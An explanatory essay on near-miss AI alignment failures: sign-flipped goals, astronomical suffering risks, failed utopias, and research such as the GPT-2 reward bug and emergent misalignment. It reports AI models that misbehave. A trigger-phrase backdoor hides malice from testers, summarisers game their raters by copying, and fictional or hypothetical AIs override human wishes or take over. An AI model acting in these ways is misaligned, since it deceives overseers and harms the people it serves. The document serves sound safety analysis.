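Tomasik called SignFlip a toy example and hoped it was unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays. Human mistakes worried him slightly more, because he remembered getting college physics problems right except for a minus sign. Several teams could specify the goal independently and compare results, which would catch most such mistakes.

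In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill all the space it can reach with happy creatures. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds are a bit abnormal. Many of the creatures live with something like severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

Tomasik expected the density of suffering to be vastly lower in MisconfiguredMinds than in SignFlip. The AI in SignFlip aims at suffering, so it looks for the arrangement of matter that produces the most, while in MisconfiguredMinds suffering is a by-product of the AI's mistake in pursuing happiness. A universe full of mentally ill minds would still be terrible, and the AI would have no reason to stop making them, because it would be succeeding by its own standards.

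The two scenarios have different implications for people who want to spread their moral views. If an animal advocate persuades humanity that insects matter, V will count insect suffering, and a SignFlip AI will torment astronomical numbers of insects that it would otherwise have ignored. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, get no protection from SignFlip, because the worst future by their standards is also the worst by those of classical utilitarians, who count happiness too. Tomasik joked that the best protection would be to care about happiness and not about suffering at all. Negative utilitarians would avoid MisconfiguredMinds, though, because they would never ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures.

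### Outcomes worse than an empty universe

A near miss is not necessarily worse than extinction. Two terms describe the outcomes that suffering-focused writers fear most, but they don't cover exactly the same outcomes.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, defined an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. They distinguished three kinds of outcome:

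- In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that even this fraction outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, there is a time when more people have mostly miserable lives than have mostly happy ones.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, miserable lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of history.

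An astronomical suffering outcome can occur in a future that looks wonderful on average. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a million of those minds lived in hellish conditions, that would be 10^19 victims, about a hundred million times the number of humans who have ever lived. A classical utilitarian might accept this because the happy lives outweigh the suffering, but someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would not.

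In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky's term "hyperexistential risk" means a risk from any AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The happy star with its 10^19 victims is an s-risk, but most people who add up happiness and suffering would not call it hyperexistential. An AI that tortured ten billion people for a year and then shut down would be a hyperexistential risk, because many people would prefer a quick death for everyone, but it would not be an s-risk, because the suffering would be small by astronomical standards.

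Both terms assume that some lives are worse than no life. Sotala and Gloor point to a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom considered that being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. But the patients were imagining these conditions, and people often adapt better than they expect. Stronger evidence comes from countries that allow euthanasia, where some people living in such conditions have chosen to die.

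### Why being close can be worse

The argument that near misses are worse than wide misses starts from the fact that only minds can suffer. A paperclip maximizer would create minds only as tools, and would otherwise turn matter into paperclips. An AI that almost shares human values would value minds themselves, and if its goal were to have as many as possible, it would create them wherever it could. Whether the universe was then filled with good lives or terrible suffering would depend on whether the AI had understood what makes those lives good.

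A good life is easy to get slightly wrong because it has many requirements. Sotala and Gloor mention the "Anna Karenina principle", named after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. A mind with company, freedom and interesting work can still be miserable if it is always in pain. Meeting nine out of ten requirements therefore doesn't necessarily make a life nine-tenths as good.

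An AI might also learn real human values in the wrong proportions. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they believed it could give women improper sexual dreams, which they thought were more important to prevent than the pain. An AI that learned its morals from historical records might give such concerns too much weight. It might also learn to enjoy cruelty or to believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, since these are human values too. Sotala and Gloor concluded that small changes to a plan for utopia could lead to much more suffering than an AI with completely alien goals would cause.

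A wide miss could still involve suffering, though. To settle space, an AI might need a huge workforce of lesser programs. Pain evolved as a way to guide behaviour, which suggests that it may be one of the simplest ways, and an AI that didn't care about suffering would use it on them whenever it helped even slightly. Gloor called programs that suffer in this way suffering subroutines. Nobody knows how simple a program can be and still suffer, so estimates of their number vary enormously.

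Gloor also thought that some wide misses would be worse than others. A paperclip maximizer has a strong reason to limit the resources it uses on anything other than paperclips, including simulations. A "paperclip protector", which only wants to keep one particular paperclip safe, would have almost no other use for a galaxy's resources, so it could run simulations for ever to reduce a tiny remaining risk. An AI that cares only about its own reward signal would be in a similar position, so Gloor considered safety work on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward, especially promising. He added that a protector might be easier to bargain with, because it wants so little.

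### The hump-shaped curve

If near misses are worse than wide misses, research that turns wide misses into near misses could do harm. Tomasik compared the relation between alignment research and the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises nothing at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. The risk would be about zero with no alignment research, because AI would not be aimed at human values at all, and zero with perfect research, because every AI would be aligned with them. It must therefore be highest at some level of research between the two.

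A small model shows where the hump comes from. Let *x* be the probability that an AI's goals are about human values at all, and let *y* be the probability that the details are right if so. Then

P(wide miss) = 1 − *x*

P(near miss) = *x* × (1 − *y*)

P(aligned) = *x* × *y*

Suppose research always raises *x* and *y* together.

| *x* and *y* | Wide miss | Near miss | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
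| 0.2 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Someone who only wants to avoid near misses should worry about progress at 0.2 but welcome it at 0.5. Nobody knows where we are on the curve, and the real curve may have a different shape, because research does not have to raise *x* and *y* at the same rate.

People who fear near misses therefore have a better option than opposing alignment research. If *x* stays at 0.5 and *y* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of a near miss falls from 25% to 5%. Gloor recommended solving the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that later progress in alignment would be less likely to cause them. For example, he suggested comparing ways of giving an AI its values by how bad the result would be if each failed. Tomasik likewise thought that research on avoiding near misses would achieve more than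 speeding up or slowing down alignment work in general.

### A chance of one in a million

Tomasik used a short calculation to show how a very unlikely sign flip could outweigh the benefits of caring about suffering. Let M be the greatest amount of suffering that anyone could create in the part of the universe we can reach. He supposed that the future will by default contain a millionth of that amount, 10⁻⁶ × M. Now suppose that people give an AI the goal of preventing suffering, and that *p* is the probability that the goal's sign gets flipped. If the sign is right, the AI prevents all suffering. If it is wrong, the AI creates M. The expected change in suffering is then

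*p* × M − 10⁻⁶ × M = (*p* − 10⁻⁶) × M

The goal does more harm than good if *p* is greater than one in a million. At one in ten million, the goal would cut expected suffering by 90%. At one in 30,000, expected suffering would be about 33 times as high as without the goal.

The result depends on suffering being rare compared with how much of it there could be. Someone who wants to minimise something already rare has little to gain from success and a great deal to lose from a flipped sign. An AI with the goal of maximising paperclips does not face this problem, because most futures contain hardly any paperclips and a flipped sign could only remove those few. The same is true of maximising happiness if one ignores suffering.

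Tomasik called the calculation simplistic and did not conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall. The figure of a millionth is only an illustration. If the default future held a thousandth of the possible suffering, *p* would have to exceed one in a thousand. The formula also leaves out happiness and any other good that an AI with human values might bring about.

Another omission is that AI developers would probably include a dislike of suffering among an AI's goals whatever any one advocate does, so a flipped sign would be a disaster either way. Tomasik also expected that if more people cared about suffering, more would study dangers like this one, which could lower *p*. He was less sure that anyone should try to write a concern for suffering directly into an AI.

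Commenters on the forum post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* gave very different estimates of the risk from a sign flip. One considered an AI that starts out knowing nothing and trains on the negative of its intended goal. The commenter put the chance that it would kill everybody before anyone noticed at less than one in a million, because the mistake would show up while the AI was still incompetent. Another first estimated the chance of this kind of catastrophe at about one in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, then lowered it to about one in 30,000 after hearing this argument.

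These two estimates fall on opposite sides of Tomasik's threshold, but neither is firm enough to show which side the true probability is on. The first commenter refused to go below one in a million mainly because they distrust very small probabilities. They would give the same odds to a mugger who claimed to be God and threatened to torture people unless paid five dollars, though they still wouldn't pay. The second replied that their estimate had a concrete basis, because a sign error of this kind had already happened once at a major AI company.

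### Reasons for doubt

Tomasik did not think it obvious that near misses would cause more total suffering than wide misses. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand enough to prevent the worst agony, such as torture or being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximizer would simulate such things if it learned something useful from them. A near-miss AI might also have a distorted idea of what sentience is and create far fewer sentient minds than a fully aligned one. And people's values include vengefulness, so a perfectly aligned AI might cause suffering too. Tomasik still worried about SignFlip and more realistic scenarios close to it, which could be so bad that they dominate the comparison even if they are very unlikely.

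A common objection is that if alignment fails, everyone dies. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "hyperexistential", wrote that most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills us, and that far fewer would lead to fates worse than death. For example, an AI trained on human approval might end up optimizing only for the signal that records approval, and once it controlled that signal, it wouldn't need living people. Soares also gives dystopia almost no chance if alignment fails.

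One reply is that training on human writing and human preferences makes an AI more likely to have goals that involve people than if its goals were drawn at random. Another is that an unlikely outcome can still matter most if it is bad enough. Soares's upper limit is half a percent, and even a hundredth of that would be 50 times Tomasik's threshold. These replies show that the risk could be important, but not that near misses are common. An AI that keeps people alive might also treat them quite well.

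Perhaps the most important objection is that alignment research also makes good outcomes more likely. In the model above, moving from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the chance of a near miss by 9 percentage points and the chance of an aligned AI by 21. If a wide miss has zero value, the move is worthwhile unless a near miss is more than 2.3 times as bad as an aligned future is good. Many people would not think a near miss is that bad, but someone who gives far more weight to suffering than to happiness easily could.

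Even that person would have to count the suffering in wide misses, which the same research makes 30 percentage points less likely in the model. If an aligned AI causes no suffering, the research reduces total suffering as long as an average wide miss contains more than 30% as much suffering as an average near miss. Whether it does depends on quantities people can only guess at, such as the number of suffering subroutines.

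Another reason to expect alignment research to reduce s-risks, according to Sotala and Gloor, is that an aligned superintelligence with enough power could prevent suffering that would otherwise happen. One example is an economy Bostrom imagined, in which uploaded minds do nothing but work. If anxious or unhappy minds turned out to be more productive, competition would fill the economy with them, even if nobody wanted that. Advanced technology could also let sadists torture victims who never die, and computer games could be filled with sentient characters who exist only for players to hurt.

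Some of these worries may rest on too gloomy a view of people. Ben West, whom Sotala and Gloor cite, argued that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". In West's view, they keep animals in factory farms because it is the cheapest way to get meat, and would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. West admitted that the desire for efficiency could also lead to suffering, as in the games just described.

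### Does a weaker AI cause more suffering?

How much suffering a misaligned AI causes may depend on its ability as well as on how far its goals are from ours. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a LessWrong post of March 2026, claims that if a misaligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) is going to defeat humanity anyway, people will probably suffer more the less capable it is when it turns against them.

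Part of the argument is that a vastly superhuman AI with something like molecular nanotechnology might kill everyone within days, before most people understood what was happening. An AI only just strong enough to win would have to fight a long war with cruder methods.

The post puts more weight on what the AI would need people for. Humans keep animals in factory farms because we can't yet make meat and leather as cheaply from scratch. We breed dogs into shapes that cause them pain because we want companionship and have no better substitute. A barely superhuman AI might use people in the same way, as workers or as material for experiments. If training had given it a distorted interest in something like humans, it would have to satisfy that interest with real ones, whereas a more capable AI could build whatever it wanted without using people. In this kind of near miss, the AI's limitations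 would cause much of the harm.

The post concludes that delaying an alignment failure is valuable even if the failure is inevitable, because the AI will be more capable by then. According to the post, the strongest objection is that a weak AI might rebel and fail, which could frighten people into taking precautions that would prevent worse disasters later. The post replies that its argument covers only cases in which the AI eventually wins, and it leaves open how likely people are to make good use of a warning.

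A reader objected that the argument does not apply to an AI that wants people to suffer. The author replied that a weak AI of that kind would grow into a strong one after a negligible transition, so both would be almost equally bad. This seems right, but it creates a problem for the original claim, because a weak AI that uses people as tools will also grow stronger and, by the post's own reasoning, stop needing them. The additional suffering would be confined mostly to one planet for a limited time. That might be horrific for everyone alive, and reason enough to prefer the quick takeover, but it is small compared with the astronomical suffering Tomasik had in mind. The author also conceded in a footnote that the substitutes a stronger AI builds might be sentient. If they were, a stronger AI could cause more suffering than a weaker one, since it could build far more substitutes.

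### A flipped sign at OpenAI

The sign error that commenters had in mind happened in 2019, during an early experiment in training language models on human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. They showed people four continuations of a text and asked them to choose the best. They used these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like a text, and then trained GPT-2 to score well on it. After training on only 5,000 comparisons, the new model wrote cheerful continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

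GPT-2 could have earned high scores with strange or broken text that happened to fool the reward model. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the original model:

R(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log[π(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*)]

Here *x* is the opening text, *y* is the continuation, *r* is the reward model's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction compares the continuation's probability under the new model, π, with its probability under the original model, ρ. On average, the penalty grows as the new model moves away from ordinary language.

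While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, because reversing the whole formula turns the penalty for unnatural text into a bonus. But the bug also reversed the penalty's own sign, so the formula still penalised unnatural text. In effect, the model was trained on −*r* but still had to write fluent English. Because the researchers had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else. According to an OpenAI blog passage quoted in the forum post, the bug was remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

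This is SignFlip on a small scale. Because the rest of the training worked, the model became "maximally bad", though only by the standards of a reward model that judged short pieces of text. It had no plans beyond the next few words and could not resist when people stopped using it. One commenter thought that a flipped reward in a more dangerous system, such as an AI that writes programs, would only make it write useless code. That may be true of many systems, but the GPT-2 case shows that an error can reverse a system's aim without damaging its abilities.

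The same project also produced a near miss that involved no bug. The researchers wanted good summaries of articles and collected 60,000 comparisons from human raters. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the raters preferred its summaries even to ones written by humans. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2* disagrees with those ratings and explains that the raters, who wanted to work fast, tended to choose any summary that copied. The reward was close to what the researchers wanted, but the model learned to copy because the reward favored it. Copied sentences are harmless, but a mismatch of this kind is much harder to notice than a reversed sign.

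### Emergent misalignment

More recent experiments have produced broadly malicious behaviour without reversing any reward. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

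In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the effect disappeared, so the original model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Its misaligned answers also appeared only with that phrase, so a tester who didn't know it would have found nothing wrong.

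Later work strengthened the effect and showed how to undo it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and nearly all their answers were coherent. Researchers at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a "toxic persona" and control much of the misaligned behaviour. They restored good behaviour by training the model further on a few hundred harmless examples.

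It takes little training to turn a helpful model into a hostile one, and this is the interesting finding for the theory of near misses. A model that has learned in detail what people value has apparently also learned what a villain would say, and further training on a narrow task can bring that out. But the models were inconsistent and behaved well most of the time. They gave their worst answers in conversation, after researchers had trained them on deliberately harmful examples, and a sentence about enslaving humanity is not evidence of a stable plan to do it. Neither these experiments nor the GPT-2 bug involved astronomical suffering or an AI capable of causing it. They make it more plausible that training can go wrong in an organised way, but they don't provide an estimate of how often this would happen with a superintelligence.

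### Keeping away from the worst designs

Yudkowsky's response to hyperexistential risk, described on Arbital, is the principle that an AI's design should be far, in the space of possible designs, from any that would lead to a fate worse than death. An AI that contains an exact description of V violates this principle, since a single error could make it maximise −V instead. The description also makes the worst outcome according to V more likely, because a rival who wants something from an AI that maximises V can threaten to bring that outcome about.

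He considered adding a decoy term W to the AI's goal, making it U = V + W. W makes the appearance of a certain meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper the worst possible event. If the sign of U flips, the AI fills the universe with such pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Anyone who wants to threaten the AI will also use the paper instead of torment. However, the AI would have a reason to remove W. Nobody would write the string if W did not exist, so the AI can best prevent the event by deleting W from the goals of its successors. Choosing an event that would occasionally happen anyway might avoid this, but then W must be weighted so that the AI makes only a small effort to prevent the event and doesn't neglect V.

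Yudkowsky preferred not to give an early AI a full description of human values at all. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators had not approved. If it had to learn from examples that people had labelled, they would use the same label for death and for everything worse. One way to express the idea is

U(*h*) = the larger of V(*h*) and V(death)

| Future | V | −V | U | −U |
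|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies quickly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torment | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that maximises −V seeks out torment, whereas one that maximises −U would rate torment and everyone's quick death equally, and quick death is probably easier to bring about. The AI that maximises −U is still a catastrophe, but it has no information that singles out the worst futures.

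Yudkowsky thought it was feasible to stay well away from fates worse than death as an additional precaution, because they are a small target. He did not think people could keep a similar distance from ordinary extinction. In his view, any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, just as a calculator that shows 34 is close to one that shows −34, and people can only prevent the errors that lead from one to the other.

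Gloor's "fail-safe" approach is similar. He suggested a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. Sotala and Gloor warned that a backup goal of reducing suffering could backfire if there were several superintelligences, because the others could create suffering to blackmail the AI that had this goal.

Two readers of the Arbital page raised problems that seem serious. One doubted that an AI can learn what people value without learning what they hate, because value is mostly comparative. To learn how much someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that with being in pain. The other pointed out that an AI that treats death and torment as equally bad will not care which it causes. If it is forced to choose between the two for all of humanity, it may choose torment. It also has no reason to help a severely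 ill person who is begging to die. An AI confined to small tasks would rarely face such choices, but if it gained wider control, the safeguard against SignFlip could produce the world in which incurable patients spend thousands of years in pain because the AI will not let them refuse treatment.

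## Failed utopias

In a failed utopia, an AI that almost shares human values arranges the world for people's benefit but leaves out something they value enough to reject the result. People could be truly happy in such a world even though they would never have chosen it. In MisconfiguredMinds, by contrast, the AI wants happy creatures but builds unhappy ones by mistake.

### A wish and 107 precautions

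Yudkowsky imagined one in his January 2009 short story *Failed Utopia #4-2*. Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes in a stone cell to find that his scars have faded and a missing fingertip has grown back. He shares the cell with a withered figure through which an AI speaks and a woman who came into existence five minutes earlier and is more beautiful than anyone he has ever met.

The AI tells its history as a fable. A man who was "almost wise" raised a young genie in secret and gave it a single wish, that people be happy, because he thought this wish contained all the others. He added 107 precautions, including that the genie must never want to lie, to arrange people's lives from outside, or to tamper with their minds. The genie then grew up over about three hours.

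The AI has concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as partners designed for them could. A precaution prevents it from changing their minds to suit each other, so it has separated them. All the men are on Mars with newly created women called verthandi, and all the women are somewhere far away with partners of their own. Stephen won't see his wife or daughter for decades, because the men must first reinvent the technology for the trip. The AI expects humanity to be considerably happier starting in about a week.

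When Stephen protests, the AI replies that it can predict every argument he will make and knows exactly how people would have wanted their genie programmed, but that its maker never programmed it to care. Stephen asks it to die. It tells him that about 89.8% of humanity has already made the same request, and that one of the precautions makes it shut down at 90%. A moment later it is gone, but everything it has done stays in place.

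The AI got a great deal right. Nobody ages, lethal violence is impossible, lesser injuries heal, and food is easy to gather. The AI told no lies and left everyone's mind as it was. The new partners are conscious people with their own feelings, and the men have real work to do in rebuilding science.

The AI ignored the value people place on particular people. Stephen wants Helen, and someone who suits him better can't replace her or his daughter. One reader complained that nobody in the story asks about friends who are girls, though even a five-year-old would have. The AI also gave no weight to people's objections. Its maker knew that people can be wrong about what will make them happy, so he didn't tell it to stop when they object. Finally, it created billions of verthandi and their counterparts to make other people happy, without giving these new beings a say.

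A longer list of precautions might not have helped. The precautions limit the means the AI can use, but its goal is still only happiness, so it picks the best plan the list allows. The device in the burning building failed in the same way. The rule against arranging lives comes closest to forbidding the separation, but the story never explains why the rule doesn't forbid it.

Another reader wondered why the AI would carry out its plan even though it could foresee being shut down as a result. One answer is that the shutdown is a simple rule, and the AI neither gains nor loses anything by triggering it. Such a rule is reliable, but here it takes effect after the harm is done, and it removes the only agent that could have taken everyone home the same day.

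### Losing one value

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, from the same month, gives the argument behind the story. The argument builds on the idea that human values are complex. Arbital's *Complexity of value* illustrates this idea with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves, and claims that no short computer program could capture the list.

Fragility is the claim that losing certain human values would remove nearly all the value of the future. Complexity alone doesn't imply this, since a long list of values could lose one and keep the rest. Yudkowsky thought the claim was true of more than one human value, but not of all of them. His *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important.

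Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It would find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a mind has a billion moments to fill, and experiences score between 0 and 100, with an average of 50. It tries a million different ones, finds one that scores 100, and repeats it for the remaining 999 million moments. If value is the sum of the scores, the mind has achieved 99.95% of the maximum. But if repeats add nothing, its total is only about 50 million, a thousandth of the 50 billion it would have reached by continuing to have new experiences of average quality.

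The essay gives two more examples of a similar kind. In the first, a mind has all the feelings people enjoy, but they are no longer connected to real events. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In the second, a mind makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that such a mind is possible.

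Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would not necessarily get bored. Boredom is useful to animals because one that never tries anything new will miss better food, but he expected a typical maximiser to explore only while exploring was useful, and then settle on the best option it had found. People want some novelty for its own sake, which he considered an accident of evolution. His argument is less convincing in a world that keeps changing, where exploring might always remain useful. But an AI that explores to find better ways of making paperclips doesn't thereby come to value variety in anyone's life.

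The world of the story has lost much less than these examples have. Its people are conscious, their pleasures are varied, and any discoveries they make will be real. The story shows how a careful programmer can miss an important value, but it is a poor example of a future with almost nothing of worth.

### How much variation can human values tolerate?

*Value is Fragile* opens with an objection. People can imagine a galaxy full of beings nothing like us, pursuing pleasures we couldn't understand, and be glad it exists. If human values allow for so much variety, an AI shouldn't need to copy them closely to produce a future we would approve of.

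Yudkowsky agreed that such a galaxy would be good, and he expected a successful future to look something like it. But he argued that the wish for a strange and wonderful universe is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximizer doesn't have. People who imagine alien civilisations assume without saying so that the aliens are conscious, enjoy their lives, and do more than repeat one experience. Those conditions are unlikely to be met unless something that steers the future cares about them.

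Yudkowsky's argument is a good reply to anyone who expects a worthwhile future whatever an AI wants, but it doesn't show how accurately the AI must copy human values. He concludes that a worthwhile future requires "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals, yet *In Praise of Boredom* suggests that if an alien species had evolved just sympathy, boredom and consciousness, we might want to be friends with it. An AI with a rough version of those three might produce a future that most people would consider good, though not the best possible.

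Small differences in values also matter more the further an AI pushes its own values. Two neighbours with different tastes can admire each other's gardens, but they might feel differently if one of them could redesign every living thing on Earth to suit her taste. The case for fragility is strongest for an AI that puts all the resources it can reach into a single goal, and weaker for one that shares power or leaves most things alone.

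### Bostrom's malignant failures

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described three "malignant" ways an AI project could fail. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, defines a malignant failure as one that involves human extinction. It adds that there is no second try, and that the builders must have succeeded at a great deal to make an AI that capable. The EA Forum's entry *malignant ai failure mode* defines it more broadly, as a failure that results in an existential catastrophe. Failed utopias can fit only the broader definition, because their inhabitants survive.

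**Perverse instantiation** means that an AI does what its makers asked in a way they didn't foresee and wouldn't want. An AI told to make people smile might directly manipulate their facial muscles or brain chemistry. It might do this even if it understood what its makers meant, because its goal is only to produce smiles.

Failed utopias come from this kind of failure. In the story, the wish for happiness comes true but causes harm its maker never considered. *Superintelligence 12* notes that the idea is as old as tales about genies and King Midas, and that it had reached fiction about AI by 1947, in Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands*. Its robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm. They take over all dangerous work, then forbid anything that might cause an injury, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy.

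A perverse instantiation is a failed utopia only if the request contains enough of what people want for the result to be worth something to them. A world of paralysed people with fixed grins doesn't qualify, because it gives them nothing they would recognise as a benefit.

**Infrastructure profusion** means that an AI turns most of the available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal. Even a modest goal, such as making exactly ten paperclips, can have this effect, because the AI can always become slightly more certain that it has succeeded, as with Gloor's paperclip protector. People lose out because they are in the way, and any who survive live on what is left over in a world that nobody has arranged for their benefit.

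**Mind crime** is the mistreatment of minds inside an AI. For example, an AI might simulate people to learn about human psychology and then delete them, or threaten to hurt simulated people as blackmail. One reader of *Superintelligence 12* doubted that mind crime belongs on the list, because it doesn't stop humans outside the computer from living their lives and could happen more than once. Mind crime can occur in good or bad worlds, so it isn't what makes a world a failed utopia.

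Someone in the same online discussion suggested another way to fail, "partial instantiation", in which part of a request is impossible and the AI carries out the rest. This could also lead to a failed utopia. For example, people might ask for long lives, lasting happiness and the company of those they love, but get only two of the three because the AI can't deliver them all.

Another reader thought it was easy to write a goal with no perverse instantiation, such as making ten paperclips and then doing nothing, without killing people or preventing the world from going on as usual. That might work for paperclips if the AI really had this goal. It doesn't help with the wish in the story, because nobody can make all of humanity happy and also let the world go on as usual.

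### Five tests

The definition of a failed utopia doesn't specify whose rejection counts, or when. Stephen rejects his new world within minutes of waking up, but he might defend it a year later, so whether it counts as a failed utopia could depend on when he judges it.

Judged by happiness alone, the world in the story is a success if the AI is right that people will be happy. One commenter pointed out that the story stops at the worst possible moment, and that two weeks later everyone may be delirious with joy. A hedonist could object that the change upset people for a week, but could hardly call it a failure.

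The world clearly fails the test of consent, since the AI asked nobody. But a strict version of this test would rule out nearly everything, because no large change has ever had everyone's agreement. The request for the AI's death is also a crude measure of consent, because someone could want the AI gone and still want to keep the restored fingertip. The verthandi could not have consented to being created, just as no human child can.

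**Endorsement on reflection.** An outcome passes this test if people would approve of it once they understood the situation and had time to think. The AI says that people who had known the true consequences would have programmed it differently, so the world fails by the standards they held beforehand, though it may pass by the standards they will hold later. One commenter was most horrified that the men could build ships and go home, but by then won't want to. The AI never altered their minds directly, but it put them in surroundings that would predictably change what they cared about.

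A commenter tried to solve the problem by wishing for a future that wouldn't make him regret the wish. The judge would be his present self, informed about the many aspects of that future. Another commenter replied that the genie would simply remove his capacity for regret, but that wouldn't satisfy the wish, because the judge is the man as he was when he made it. The harder problem is that no ordinary person could understand everything a superintelligence might do, so the AI would have to enhance the judge first. The more it enhanced him, the less reason there would be to treat his verdict as the original man's.

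People's later approval of an outcome is weak evidence that it is good. Forethought notes that even the victims of past injustices, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, often did not see them as wrong. People could likewise come to accept a pleasant exile.

The result for autonomy is mixed. The AI made one enormous decision for everybody and then disappeared. The men on Mars can govern themselves, choose their own projects, and turn down the verthandi. They have more freedom than the people in the caretaker world, whose AI never leaves. But for someone in Stephen's position, the choice of whom to live with may matter more than all the others.

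People can in principle undo the separation, and since they don't age, a few decades is a small part of their lives. But much of it is permanent, because Helen won't wait, and by the time the men can travel, sending everyone back would break up billions of new couples, including verthandi who have done nothing wrong.

Small changes to the story show which test matters most to a reader:

| Version | Happy after a month? | Agreed beforehand? | Approve afterwards? | Can they go back? |
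|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | Yes, if the AI is right | No | Probably | After decades |
| The AI moves only those who say yes | Yes, if the AI is right | Yes | Probably | After decades |
| The AI also erases all memory of old families | Yes | No | Yes, because of the erasure | They don't know there is anything to go back to |
| A free ship leaves for home every week | Perhaps a little less | No | Those who stay probably do | Yes |

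Someone who cares only about happiness has little reason to prefer any of these versions, except that the memory loss would spare people an unhappy week. Anyone who cares about consent will accept only the second. The weekly ship is harder to judge. Within a month nobody would be on Mars against their will, so the kidnapping would still be wrong, but it would be more like a crime than a ruined future.

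### Readers who would move in

Many readers of the story said its world didn't sound bad at all. One called it an epic improvement on the present and on nearly every utopia he had read about. Another proposed a poll on whether people would rather live in the story's world or have the living standards of 2009 for ever, with old age, death and poverty. Yudkowsky was surprised. He suspected people were being contrary, and wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before they stopped defending it.

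Yet he also said that he would probably press a button that swapped our world for this one, because people are dying now and the new world would allow more time to build a better AI. This is consistent with calling it a failure, because the world of the story improves on that of 2009 by saving everyone from ageing and murder, but the same AI could have made a far better one. A commenter suggested the word "mehtopia" for a future much better than our world but much worse than it could have been, though he doubted that this one was good enough to qualify, because people could still abuse one another.

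Several critics thought first of the people they would lose. One expected that in her fifties she would still care about her father, whoever she was living with. Another commenter, writing years later, accepted such losses but thought the gains were larger. Economists call this a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, meaning that the winners gain enough that they could in theory compensate the losers. In the story nobody compensates the losers, and Stephen might say that nothing could make up for their loss.

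The comments don't show what humanity as a whole would think. Readers of a forum about AI and life extension are unusually keen on living for ever, and single people have less to lose from the arrangement than Stephen does. Yudkowsky wondered whether as many women would find the other planet perfectly fine. Still, contrariness doesn't entirely explain the disagreement. Both groups knew the same facts, but those who liked the world mostly mentioned health, long life and happiness, while those who hated it mentioned broken promises and missing children.

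### When a good future looks wrong

People might also reject a future because it is unfamiliar. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the present. Franklin would probably agree that life has improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky argues that a good future should shock us too, because it will be better in ways we aren't ready for.

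*Building Weirdtopia* sets readers the exercise of imagining a weirdtopia, a future that contradicts their beliefs and is arguably better than their utopia. Utopias and dystopias both confirm what their author already believed. A libertarian, for example, imagines a utopia with free markets and a dystopia with regulators.

Yudkowsky's example is public understanding of science. In the utopia, everyone reads good science books, and in the dystopia, people find science boring or treasonous. In the weirdtopia, science is secret. People join societies with fearsome initiation rites and rediscover the laws of nature for themselves, because being told the answers would spoil the surprise. Yudkowsky had always thought of science as public knowledge, but he was half persuaded by the secret version.

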